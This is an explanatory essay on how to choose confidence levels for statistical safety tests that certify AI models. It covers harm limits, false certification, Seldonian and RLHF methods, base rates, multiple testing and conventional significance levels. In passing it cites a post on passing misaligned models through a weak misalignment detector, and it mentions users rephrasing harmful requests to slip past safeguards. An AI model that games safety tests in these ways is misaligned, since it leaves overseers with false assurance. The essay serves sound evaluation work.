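# How sure must a safety test be? Choosing confidence levels for AI safety constraints by decision theory

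## What a safety test certifies and how it can err

A safety test for an AI model uses a sample of the model's behaviour to decide whether the model does a particular harm rarely enough for release. A tester runs the model on a set of tasks, marks each output as harmful or harmless, and passes or fails the model based on how many are harmful. The sample is always smaller than the use the model will see after release, so the result depends partly on luck. A model that gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of fifty has about a 13 percent chance of giving none in a hundred conversations, and a tester who saw only those hundred would see no sign of the problem.

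The designer of a test can make this mistake as rare as they like, but doing so requires more testing or means rejecting more good models. They must therefore choose how high an error rate to allow. Most machine learning papers use 5 or 10 percent, usually without giving a reason. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several ways to set the rate.

The *harm rate*, p, is the probability that one use of the model, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, produces the harm in question. The *harm limit*, h, is the largest harm rate at which the model counts as safe. Testers can't observe p directly, so they make inferences about it from a finite number of outputs. Someone has to choose h, deciding, for example, that one bad answer in a hundred is tolerable but one in fifty is not.

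People easily confuse h, the limit on the probability of harm, with the probability that the test passes a model that exceeds that limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a paper on keeping automated decision-makers within safety limits, gives the example requirement that "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%". On the natural reading, this sets h, but the designer must still decide how sure to be that the model meets it. A hospital might demand a tumour classifier that misses at most 0.1 percent of malignant tumours and accept a 5 percent chance that its test passes a classifier that misses more.

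### The two errors

A test can go wrong in two ways. *False certification* is passing a model whose harm rate is above the limit, and *false refusal* is failing a safe model. The *permitted error*, δ (delta), is the largest probability of false certification that the designer allows. The *confidence level* is 1 − δ, so a permitted error of 5 percent means 95 percent confidence. The probability of false refusal is β (beta), and the *power* of the test, 1 − β, is the probability that it passes a safe model. Power depends on how far the model's harm rate is below the limit, because a model just under the limit behaves almost exactly like one just over it.

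Statisticians treat certification as a test of a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless there is strong enough evidence against it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on certifying language models, uses the null hypothesis that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit. The model is certified if the test rejects that hypothesis. False certification is then a Type I error, and false refusal, which needlessly keeps a useful model off the market, is a Type II error.

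The test takes "unsafe" as its null hypothesis because a test of this kind keeps the Type I error rate below a limit fixed in advance, while the Type II error rate depends on the sample size. If the null hypothesis were "safe" and a tester tried a model ten times, a model that does harm in 5 percent of uses would show no harm about 60 percent of the time. The tester would then not reject the null hypothesis, and the model would pass on almost no evidence. The less testing the developer did, the more likely the model would be to pass. When the null hypothesis is "unsafe", a model with too little evidence is refused, so whoever wants it released has to supply the data.

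Symbols vary between papers, so readers should check them in each one. Feng and colleagues use α (alpha) for the harm limit and ζ (zeta) for the permitted error, while medical statisticians generally use α for the permitted error. *SMC-ES* (2026), on control policies with statistical guarantees, uses ε (epsilon) for the limit and δ for the permitted error. Other authors write the limit as τ (tau), and some call δ the "confidence level", so that a "confidence level of 0.1" means 90 percent confidence. Here p, h and δ keep the meanings given above.

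### Counting harms

In the simplest test, the tester runs the model n times on independently drawn uses and passes it only if no run produces the harm.

Each run is harmless with probability 1 − p, so a model with harm rate p gets through all n with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability falls as p rises, which means that among unsafe models the likeliest to slip through is the one barely over the limit. The tester therefore needs (1 − h)^n to be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

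n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − h).

For a limit of 1 percent and a permitted error of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 clean runs.

The same equation can be solved for the largest harm rate consistent with a clean record at a given confidence level. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small medical trials: after n patients and no adverse event, the upper limit on the event rate is 1 − δ^(1/n). They apply it to cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes some hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, doctors can say with 90 percent confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. This conclusion is weak because seven patients provide very little data.

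At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small h, the logarithm of 1 − h is about −h. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30, as a reminder that a complication they have never seen may still occur. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. After 100 patients and no cardiac arrests, the rule puts the upper limit on the risk at 3 percent, which a hospital may well find too high to ignore.

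For other permitted errors, the 3 becomes ln(1/δ), which is 2.3 at 10 percent, 4.6 at 1 percent, and 6.9 at 0.1 percent. Cutting the permitted error a hundredfold, from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, therefore only triples the number of clean runs needed, while cutting the harm limit a hundredfold multiplies it by a hundred.

Besides requiring many trials, the test rejects some good models. A model with a harm rate of 0.2 percent is five times safer than a 1 percent limit requires, yet it fails the 299-run test 45 percent of the time, because a single harmful output is enough to fail. The tester can't get a smaller δ from the same 299 runs, because allowing no harmful outputs is already the strictest rule short of rejecting every model.

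With more runs, the tester can allow a few harms and still pass a model, so the trade-off between the two errors becomes visible. Suppose the tester has 1,000 runs and the limit on the harm rate is 1 percent. For each permitted chance of passing an unsafe model, the binomial distribution gives the largest number of harms that still counts as a pass. That number determines the chance of failing the model whose harm rate is 0.2 percent.

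| Permitted error (δ) | Most harms in 1,000 runs that still earn a pass | Chance of refusing a model with harm rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2% |
| 5% | 4 | 5% |
| 1% | 2 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 86% |

The jump between the second and third rows is partly because the number of allowed harms must be a whole number. A rule that allowed three harms would have a false-certification probability of 1.007 percent, just above the permitted 1 percent. In general, with n fixed, a smaller δ requires a stricter pass mark, which rejects more safe models. Only more data reduces both errors at once. With 1,500 runs and up to six harms allowed, the tester meets a permitted error of 1 percent and rejects the same model only about 3 percent of the time.

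All of this assumes that the tester can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. In large tests, another language model often judges the outputs, and Feng and colleagues analyse how its errors affect the test. Suppose the judge flags 90 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. A model exactly at a 1 percent harm limit will then have a flag rate of 0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.01, or 5.85 percent, so the test should use 5.85 percent as the limit on the flag rate. But the tester has only estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge really flags 4 percent of harmless outputs, a flag rate of 5.85 percent corresponds to a harm rate above 2 percent, more than double the limit. Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human-labelled outputs and tighten the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty.

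### The Seldonian framework

Testing a finished model is half of a larger scheme in which the guarantee applies to the training procedure itself. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) calls such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of bad behaviour, g, and a permitted error, δ. By convention, g is zero or less when the model is acceptable; for a harm rate, g would be p − h. The algorithm then takes four steps.

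1. It splits the data into two parts, one for training and one for the safety test.
2. On the first part it trains a single candidate model, looking for one that does its main job well and seems likely to pass the test to come.
3. On the second part, which played no role in training, it computes an upper bound on g for the candidate: a number that falls below the true value of g with probability at most δ.
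4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

One of their examples predicts the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the errors for the two groups differed by roughly 0.3 grade points. In the Seldonian version, the user limits this difference to 0.05 points and sets δ to 5 percent. The simplest version of the algorithm uses only a fifth of the data for training and the rest for the safety test.

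Writing D for the data and alg(D) for whatever the algorithm returns, the guarantee is

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm can fail only by returning a candidate whose true g is above zero, because "No Solution Found" counts as safe. It returns a candidate only when the upper bound on g is at or below zero. A failure therefore requires the true g to be above its upper bound, and step 3 limits the probability of that to δ. This proof does not depend on how the candidate was produced or how good it is.

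The guarantee does depend on splitting the data. If the algorithm could search through many models and keep any that passed on the same data, each would have its own chance of passing by luck. Thomas and colleagues show that the probability of returning an unsafe model could then grow to δ times the number of models in the search. With δ at 5 percent, that reaches 100 percent at twenty models, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

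The randomness in the formula comes from the data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the work, that a given model is either safe or unsafe. δ limits how often the whole procedure goes wrong. If someone drew many fresh datasets and trained on each, at most about 100δ percent of the runs would end in an unsafe model. This is different from the probability that a model is unsafe given that it has passed.

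The guarantee also does not limit false refusals. Thomas and colleagues note that an algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy it. Their web overview, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, gives two ordinary reasons for that result. The user may have asked for something impossible, such as meeting several conflicting definitions of fairness, or for very high confidence from very little data. Counting a refusal as safe makes sense when there is a fallback, such as the treatment a patient already receives. It makes less sense when somebody has to act either way, and Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit such cases.

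How often refusals happen depends a good deal on how the upper bound is calculated. Hoeffding's inequality works for any bounded measure, whatever its distribution, and adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2m) to the average of m measurements that lie between 0 and 1. Because it is so general, it requires more trials. For a harm limit of 1 percent, a permitted error of 5 percent and no harm observed, it requires 14,979, about fifty times the 299 that the exact count needs. For measures that aren't simple yes-or-no counts, the usual alternative is Student's t-test, which gives much tighter bounds but assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation *quasi-Seldonian*, because its guarantee holds only approximately.

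*Conformal Policy Control* identifies another limitation of Seldonian algorithms, which can certify their own output but can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained. This is true of the framework as a whole, but the safety test in steps 3 and 4 works on anyone's model, provided the tester has data that the developer didn't use.

### A language-model application

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. Like the earlier Safe RLHF, the paper's method, HC-RLHF, uses human comparisons to learn a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. The training step maximises reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of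 the average cost under a limit τ. The safety test then computes an upper bound on the average cost from held-out prompts (4,000 in the main setup) and allows the model's release only if the bound is within the limit.

So the limit here applies to an average score from a learned model, not to a harm rate as defined above. The average can stay within the limit even if an occasional answer is terrible.

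The experiments used three small open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, each time on 1,000 training examples resampled from their data. They then measured the resulting models on a large separate dataset and found that none of the 30 was unsafe.

The zero-failure formula shows how strong this evidence is. An algorithm that failed exactly 10 percent of the time would produce thirty clean runs with probability 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. By the same formula, thirty clean runs put a 95 percent upper limit of 9.5 percent on the failure rate. That is just enough to support the claim of "at most 10 percent", which needs at least 29 clean runs. It doesn't support a much stronger claim, because an algorithm with a 5 percent failure rate would also produce thirty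 clean runs about one time in five. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all drew on the same pool of data.

All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the runs provide no evidence on whether it would catch an unsafe one. The limit may have been easy to meet. In a second experiment, on LLaMA3.2-3B, Safe RLHF, which has no safety test, also produced a safe model at τ = 0.

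That second experiment varied the limit, with lower values being stricter. HC-RLHF returned a safe model at all five settings (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF produced unsafe models at −9 and −12. This difference favors HC-RLHF, but it comes from a single trial. If HC-RLHF failed 10 percent of the time at each setting, independently, it would still have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at all five. Chittepu and colleagues say that one trial can't settle whether Safe RLHF meets the guarantee, and it can't settle whether HC-RLHF does either.

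Their theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the average cost in the sample follows a normal distribution, as the t-test requires. This is a reasonable approximation with thousands of prompts, but Thomas and colleagues warned in 2019 against assuming normality to turn a quasi-Seldonian algorithm into a Seldonian one, which is more or less what the theorem does. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as a substitute where costs are bounded. The second assumption, which matters more in practice, is that the prompts people send after release come from the same distribution as the prompts in the test. The paper acknowledges that users who learn to rephrase a harmful request until it works will violate this assumption.

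Chittepu and colleagues give no reason, from decision theory or anywhere else, for choosing δ = 0.1. The value appears among the experimental settings, once as a "confidence level" and once as a "failure probability". They had enough data to use a much smaller δ in the safety test. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the t-test at δ = 0.1 puts the upper bound about 0.02 standard deviations above the average cost in the sample. At δ = 0.001, a permitted error a hundred times smaller, the bound would still be only about 0.05 standard deviations above it.

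## The chance that a certified model is unsafe

The permitted error δ limits how often unsafe models pass a test. Someone deciding whether to use a model that has passed needs a different number, the chance that this model is unsafe. People use the phrase "the probability of certifying an unsafe model" for either one, and sometimes for a third quantity. If a round of testing means that a developer submits one model and a tester tests it once, the phrase can mean:

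- the chance that an unsafe model passes;
- the chance that a round ends in a false certification, which requires the model to be unsafe and also to pass;
- the chance that a model which has passed is unsafe, which is its posterior probability.

δ limits how often unsafe models pass, so it also limits how often rounds end in false certification. It puts no limit on the posterior probability, which depends on how many of the submitted models were unsafe to begin with.

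### How the base rate changes the answer

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models to a test with a permitted error of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent, and half of the models are unsafe. Then 25 of the 500 unsafe models and 400 of the 500 safe ones pass, so about 6 percent of the certified models (25 of 425) are unsafe. If 900 of the 1,000 models are unsafe, 45 unsafe models and 80 safe ones pass the same test, and 36 percent of the certified models are unsafe.

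| Submitted models that are unsafe | Rounds that end in a false certification | Certified models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 6% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 4.95% | 86% |

The calculation is shorter in odds. A pass multiplies the prior odds O that a model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio δ/(1 − β), here 0.05/0.8 or 1/16. Prior odds of nine to one therefore become 9/16, a probability of 36 percent. To reduce that to 5 percent at the same power, the tester would have to lower the permitted error to about 0.5 percent. Lower power also raises this probability, because fewer safe models pass. If half of the models are unsafe and the power drops from 80 to 40 percent, the unsafe share of certified models rises from 6 to 11 percent.

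These figures assume the worst case, in which every unsafe model is just over the limit and passes with probability δ. The true share of certified models that are unsafe is lower if most unsafe models are far over the limit. For example, a model with a 2 percent harm rate passes the 299-run test for a 1 percent limit only about 0.2 percent of the time.

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) present a procedure for certifying that a dataset for training robots contains at most a given fraction of unsafe examples. They note that δ limits the chance of issuing a wrong certificate, and that the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be higher than δ when certificates are rare. In their experiments, the procedure issued certificates on only four of fifteen tasks. The Seldonian guarantee has the same form, because it counts "No Solution Found" as safe. If all of an algorithm's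 candidates were unsafe, it could still satisfy the guarantee at δ = 5 percent by returning a model in at most one round out of twenty, and every model it returned would be unsafe.

Many safety tests provide much weaker evidence than a likelihood ratio of one sixteenth. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that does harm once in a thousand uses has a 73 percent chance of a clean record on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. If a model is equally likely before the test to be harmful at this rate or never to do harm, a clean record lowers the chance that it is harmful only from 50 to 42 percent. An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, considers a less favourable case, in which 1 percent of models are aligned with their developers' intentions and aligned models are twice as likely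 to pass as misaligned ones. A model that passes then has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

### Whether a single model has a probability of being unsafe

Thomas and colleagues (2017) argue against requiring that a particular model be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. A fixed model is either safe or unsafe, so for a frequentist that probability can only be 1 or 0. The requirement then amounts to "return a safe model", which doesn't help anyone who can't tell which models are safe. Thomas and colleagues therefore attach the probability to the procedure, whose data and output vary from one run to the next.

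They also consider and reject a requirement on belief, under which the data should support the model's safety to a degree of at least 1 − δ. Their main objection is again that a large enough search will find models that look safe by luck. This is a good objection to the measures of belief they discuss, which are built from likelihoods or confidence bounds. It doesn't apply to a posterior probability with an accurate prior, because the prior already reflects how rare safe models are, and searching through more models doesn't change the evidence about any one of them.

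Arjas and Gasbarra (2026), in *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial*, give the Bayesian reply for drug trials. The Type I error rate is how often a trial would endorse a treatment that doesn't work. They argue that regulators should drop it and directly limit the probability that an endorsement is false. In their example, which uses the same δ and power as the one above, 20 percent of positive results are false if one treatment in five works, and 36 percent are false if one in ten works. For a Bayesian, probability describes what someone knows, so a model can have a 36 percent chance of being unsafe even though its harm rate is fixed, just as a coin that has already landed under someone's hand has a 50 percent chance of being heads.

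The prior is hard to choose. Arjas and Gasbarra suggest that regulators approve a sceptical prior for claims that a treatment works, and they point out that the choice matters less as data accumulate. But they discuss simulations in which error control got worse as the prior moved away from the true distribution of treatment effects, especially when analysts checked the data more often. Drug regulators have records of many past trials, while a new kind of AI model may have no comparable record. Developers also choose which models to submit, so the base rate of unsafe models can change.

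The two sides agree on the arithmetic. In a long series of submissions, the share of certified models that are unsafe is an ordinary frequency, which a frequentist can accept. The two sides disagree about a single model that belongs to no obvious series. For such a model, δ has the advantage of needing no prior, but a buyer can't use it to judge how far to trust the certificate.

### Testing many models

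A developer whose model fails can change it and try again. If a tester independently tests 20 unsafe candidates, each with the permitted 5 percent chance of passing, the chance of at least one false certification is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. That chance already exceeds 50 percent by the fourteenth candidate. The same is true if the tester tests one unsafe model repeatedly, with a fresh sample each time, and accepts any pass.

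The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false certification in a set of tests. *StreamLTT* (2026), a paper on certifying decision policies, counts a family-wise error whenever any certified policy exceeds its risk target, even if all the others are safe. This standard is sensible when the developer will release one of the certified models, because that model may be the unsafe one. Picking the candidate with the best score makes releasing an unsafe model more likely. *Conformal Policy Control* connects this to the *optimizer's curse*, which means that the option that looks best among many uncertain ones is often the one whose estimate is most wrong in its favour.

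The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so 20 tests at 0.25 percent each have a family-wise error rate of at most 5 percent. This holds even if the tests share prompts and their results are correlated. For a harm limit of 1 percent, each candidate needs 597 clean runs instead of 299.

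*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses this correction to certify settings for a language model. A second model, the guardrail, checks the text as the language model writes it. When the guardrail flags a claim, the system goes back and rewrites that part. A threshold determines how readily it does so, and each threshold is a separate candidate setting. For each setting, *C-SafeGen* computes a p-value, which measures how surprising the results would be if the risk were above the limit, and certifies the setting if the p-value is below that setting's share of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting is then within the limit, so the developer can choose whichever works best.

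They tried this on two sets of harmful requests with a risk limit of 10 percent, and the measured risk stayed below the limit at every setting they reported. This is consistent with the guarantee, but it doesn't show that the correction can catch an unsafe setting, because none of those settings was unsafe. The guardrail also defines the risk, so the certificate doesn't cover harms that the guardrail misses. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that new kinds of requests after release could break the guarantee.

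Fewer safe models fail under other corrections. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 candidates, it compares the smallest with δ/20, the next with δ/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses a weighted version that gives some candidates a larger share of δ, with weights chosen before any data come in.

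*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes another option, which is to test the candidates in an order fixed in advance, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe model can then be certified only if the first unsafe model in the order passes, which has probability at most δ. But one unlucky failure near the start ends the search, so it makes sense to start with the candidates most likely to pass.

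All of these need a complete list of candidates, because a developer who tries thirty versions and corrects for three has very little protection. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* recommends including any fallback models before testing starts, and warns against changing models until one gives the desired result.

If the number of attempts is unknown, the tester can divide δ over an endless series. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, compares ways of doing this for AI systems that lose their certificates and reapply. Using the full δ every time, which deVadoss describes as the usual practice, gives no overall protection. Halving it each time (δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on) keeps the total within δ but eventually makes passing impossible. With a 5 percent total, a 1 percent harm limit and 1,000 runs per attempt, even a system with no harmful runs fails from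 the eleventh attempt on. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a series that shrinks more slowly. It would require 897 clean runs on the twentieth attempt, compared with 1,678 under halving.

deVadoss also considers *alpha-investing*, in which each test spends part of an error budget and each certification earns some back. This roughly limits the expected share of certificates that are false, which deVadoss suggests is what a regulator cares about. It is closer to the posterior probability than δ is, and needs no prior. But it doesn't limit the chance of at least one false certification, so it fits a regulator who issues many certificates for minor harms better than one for whom a single mistake would be a disaster.

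When one model must pass ten tests for ten different harms, no correction is necessary, because a model that is unsafe in any one respect still has to pass the test for that harm. However, requiring it to pass every test increases false refusals. If each test has a power of 80 percent and the results are independent, a model that is safe in all ten respects passes all ten tests only 11 percent of the time.

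### Limits on average harm

The guarantees described so far limit the harm rate with high probability. *Conformal risk control* limits average harm instead, and has no δ to choose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) averages over both the calibration data, which the tester uses to make the decision, and the next use of the system. A refusal counts as no harm if there is a safe fallback.

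In the pass-or-fail case, the tester adds one imaginary harmful run to the record and passes the model if the resulting harm rate is within the limit. For a limit of 1 percent, 99 clean runs are enough, about a third of the usual 299. A model with a harm rate of 2 percent would pass this test 14 percent of the time. The average harm rate still stays within the limit because more harmful models pass less often.

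*Conformal Policy Control* points out that neither a guarantee on the average harm rate nor a high-probability guarantee is always stronger. Suppose a procedure releases a harmless model nine times out of ten and otherwise releases a model with a 10 percent harm rate. Its average harm rate is 1 percent, but it exceeds a 1 percent limit in a tenth of releases, twice what a δ of 5 percent allows. Another procedure might release a model with a 1 percent harm rate 95 percent of the time and one that always does harm the other 5 percent. It satisfies the high-probability guarantee, but its average harm rate is almost 6 percent.

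The average guarantee often permits more useful behaviour. In one experiment in *Conformal Policy Control*, the system removed doubtful claims from a chatbot's medical answers to keep the average share of false claims among the rest below a target. It met the target and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more. One alternative, Learn Then Test, was more cautious because it gives a high-probability guarantee.

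A limit on the average suits frequent, minor harms that add up, such as small factual errors across millions of answers, where good results in one place can make up for bad ones in another. *Conformal Policy Control* recommends it for deciding whether a system is safe across a population, but considers it less informative about a particular action in a single case. A high-probability limit is better for severe or irreversible harms, because a developer who releases one dangerous model can't offset the damage with the safe models that other datasets would have produced. But this limit doesn't restrict how dangerous the model is when the guarantee fails, so δ has to be small when the worst case is very bad. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) shows how to limit severity directly, using *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

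A tester can also turn a limit on the average harm rate into a high-probability limit. By Markov's inequality, if the average harm rate is at most 0.05 percent, the chance of releasing a model with a harm rate above 1 percent is at most 5 percent. Keeping the average that low with the pass-or-fail rule takes 1,999 clean runs, while testing for the 1 percent limit directly takes 299.

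## Conventional levels and the dispute over them

Setting a high-probability limit requires choosing a value for δ, and most people choose one already in use. The most common value, 5 percent, comes from agricultural research in the 1920s, where it was used for a different purpose.

### The origin of 5 percent

Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, suggested the 5 percent level in a 1925 handbook for researchers. When measurements follow a normal distribution, about one in twenty lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average. Fisher found it convenient to round this to two and treat anything further out as significant. His tables made this cutoff easy to use. For one common test, copyright kept him from reprinting the existing table of probabilities, so he listed the results needed to reach a few chosen levels, a layout he thought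 was handier anyway. Researchers could use this table to see whether a result had passed the 5 percent level, but not to read off its exact probability.

In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) wrote that he ignored any result that missed the 5 percent level, and regarded a fact as established only when a properly designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach it. So he used 5 percent to choose which results deserved another experiment. A blog post, *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), explains why such a loose threshold suited his work. If a researcher wrongly reported that a new method raised crop yields, others would try it, fail and drop it, which would do less harm than missing a method that worked.

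A safety test differs from Fisher's trials on both counts. In his trials, a Type I error meant some wasted work on a useless method. In certification it means releasing a harmful model, which is often worse than rejecting a safe one. A model that passes also goes straight to users, usually without other laboratories repeating the test. A single test at 5 percent therefore lacks the repetition Fisher relied on when he used that level. A model exactly at the harm limit would pass one such test 1 time in 20, but would pass three independent tests only 1 time in 8,000.

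Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who introduced the Type II error, declined to recommend a particular level. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) compares the choice to an old question about how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, they argued, depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous released criminals are, and current views on punishment. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". Neyman and Pearson (1928) had already written that tests "give no final verdict" and only help the person using them to reach one.

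Neyman and Pearson were concerned with actions more than beliefs. They doubted that a test could provide valuable evidence about any single hypothesis, so they proposed rules of behaviour whose long-run error rate would not exceed a chosen limit. Birnbaum (1977) describes the standard example, a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample from a batch and must decide whether to put the batch on the market. A developer deciding whether to release a model is in much the same position, except that the manufacturer judges thousands of batches and the developer may judge only a few models a year.

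Later researchers combined Fisher's tests with Neyman and Pearson's, as Holmberg (2023) recounts in *Reexamining Statistical Significance and P-Values in Nursing Research*. The 5 percent level remained a default for almost every kind of test.

### Levels in other fields

Drug regulators usually allow a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. This figure comes from the two-sided test at 5 percent, which looks for both benefit and harm and gives each direction half of the permitted error. Only a benefit leads to approval. Regulators ask companies that test only for benefit to use 2.5 percent as well, since otherwise they would face an easier test. The US Food and Drug Administration has traditionally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug passes both only once in 1,600 times. The usual level is the same for a fatal cancer as for mild insomnia, although researchers who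 calculate it separately for each disease get very different answers.

Geneticists who search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease test each variant at a significance level of 5 in 100 million. This is a 5 percent level with a Bonferroni correction for about a million comparisons, which keeps the chance of at least one false positive in the whole search at about 5 percent.

Particle physicists claim a discovery at *five sigma*, meaning the signal is five standard deviations above what they would expect without a new particle. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, gives the corresponding one-sided probability as 2.87 in 10 million. Physicists are this strict because they look for signals in many places at once, they can underestimate the errors of their instruments, and weaker signals have often vanished when more data came in. Cousins nevertheless calls a single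 five-sigma rule for every claim "without foundation", because the right level also depends on how believable the claim was beforehand and on the costs of a false discovery and a missed one.

### Levels in AI certification papers

Papers on certifying AI systems allow error probabilities from 10 percent down to 1 percent, and the level doesn't correspond to how serious the harm is. Thomas and colleagues allowed 5 percent for an unfair gap in predicted grades, while Chittepu and colleagues allowed 10 percent for harmful chatbot answers, without giving a reason. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which bounds how often a model responds harmfully to a given prompt, reports 99 percent confidence intervals, equivalent to a 1 percent error probability.

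*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses both the 5 percent and 1 percent levels. To rule out a harm rate of one in a thousand, a benchmark needs about 3,000 clean prompts at 5 percent and about 4,600 at 1 percent. The largest of the eight benchmarks it reviews has 2,100 prompts, which is too few at either level, so the choice of level makes no difference for a harm that rare.

Some researchers leave the choice to the user. Kang and colleagues call δ the "desired tolerance level", which makes it sound like a matter of taste. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to make a closely related choice. They point out that the EU AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, make safety a goal without specifying how much risk is acceptable. They want the authority to set an "acceptable failure probability", as in aviation, where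 a safety-critical function may fail at most once in a billion hours. They write this probability as δ, but it is the harm limit h. The authority would also set the conditions of use, but not the permitted error.

### For and against a convention

The main advantage of a conventional level is that nobody can adjust it to suit a result. Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times against a 1 percent harm limit and sees five harms. A model exactly at the limit would do this well about 6.6 percent of the time, so the model passes at δ = 10 percent and fails at 5 percent. A developer who could choose δ after seeing this result could find published precedents for 10 percent. But δ limits how often the procedure goes wrong only if someone sets it before the test, and Cousins makes the same point about reading a p-value as an error rate. A developer who always used whichever of the two levels gave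 a pass would be testing at 10 percent, even if the certificate listed 5 percent.

A common level also makes results easier to compare, because every benchmark's size is then judged by the same standard. At the 5 percent level, seven of the eight benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* are large enough to test for a harm rate of 1 percent. StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, is one of the seven, but it would be too small at the 1 percent level, which requires 459.

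These are good reasons to agree on a level before testing, but they don't favor 5 percent over 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Testers can also make results comparable by publishing the number of runs and harms, so that readers can apply whatever level they like.

The main objection to a conventional confidence level is that it does not account for how bad each kind of error would be. It allows the same chance of wrongly passing a chatbot whether the chatbot is occasionally rude or helps people make weapons. It also does not account for the prior probability that a model is unsafe, although the share of certified models that are unsafe depends heavily on it.

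A fixed level also wastes large samples. With 10,000 runs and a harm limit of 1 percent, a tester who uses the 5 percent level will pass a model with up to 83 harms. If the tester allowed only 52, a model exactly at the limit would pass less than once in a million times, and a model with a harm rate of 0.2 percent would fail even more rarely. Keeping the 5 percent level therefore means accepting a one-in-twenty risk of passing a model at the limit for almost no benefit, unless the models worth passing are close to the limit.

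### The proposal for a 0.5 percent level

During the 2010s, researchers who repeated published experiments in psychology and other fields often failed to get the same results. The American Statistical Association responded in 2016 with a statement on p-values, warning against basing scientific conclusions, or business and policy decisions, only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Statisticians then disagreed about what to do instead.

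*Redefine Statistical Significance* (Benjamin and 71 co-authors, 2018) proposed lowering the default significance level for claims of new discoveries from 5 percent to 0.5 percent and calling results between the two levels "suggestive". One of its arguments uses the *Bayes factor*, which measures how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. According to *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026), the 2018 paper equates a p-value of about 5 percent with a Bayes factor of only 2.5 to 3.4, which most Bayesians consider weak evidence. A p-value of 0.5 percent corresponds to a factor between 14 and 26.

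Lakens, Adolfi and 86 colleagues (2018) object in their reply, *Justify your alpha*, that these figures hold only for two-sided tests of a null hypothesis that names one exact value, such as an effect of zero. They also see no reason to match one arbitrary threshold to another. Machete adds that a significance test is meant to control error rates, not to compare how well two hypotheses explain the data.

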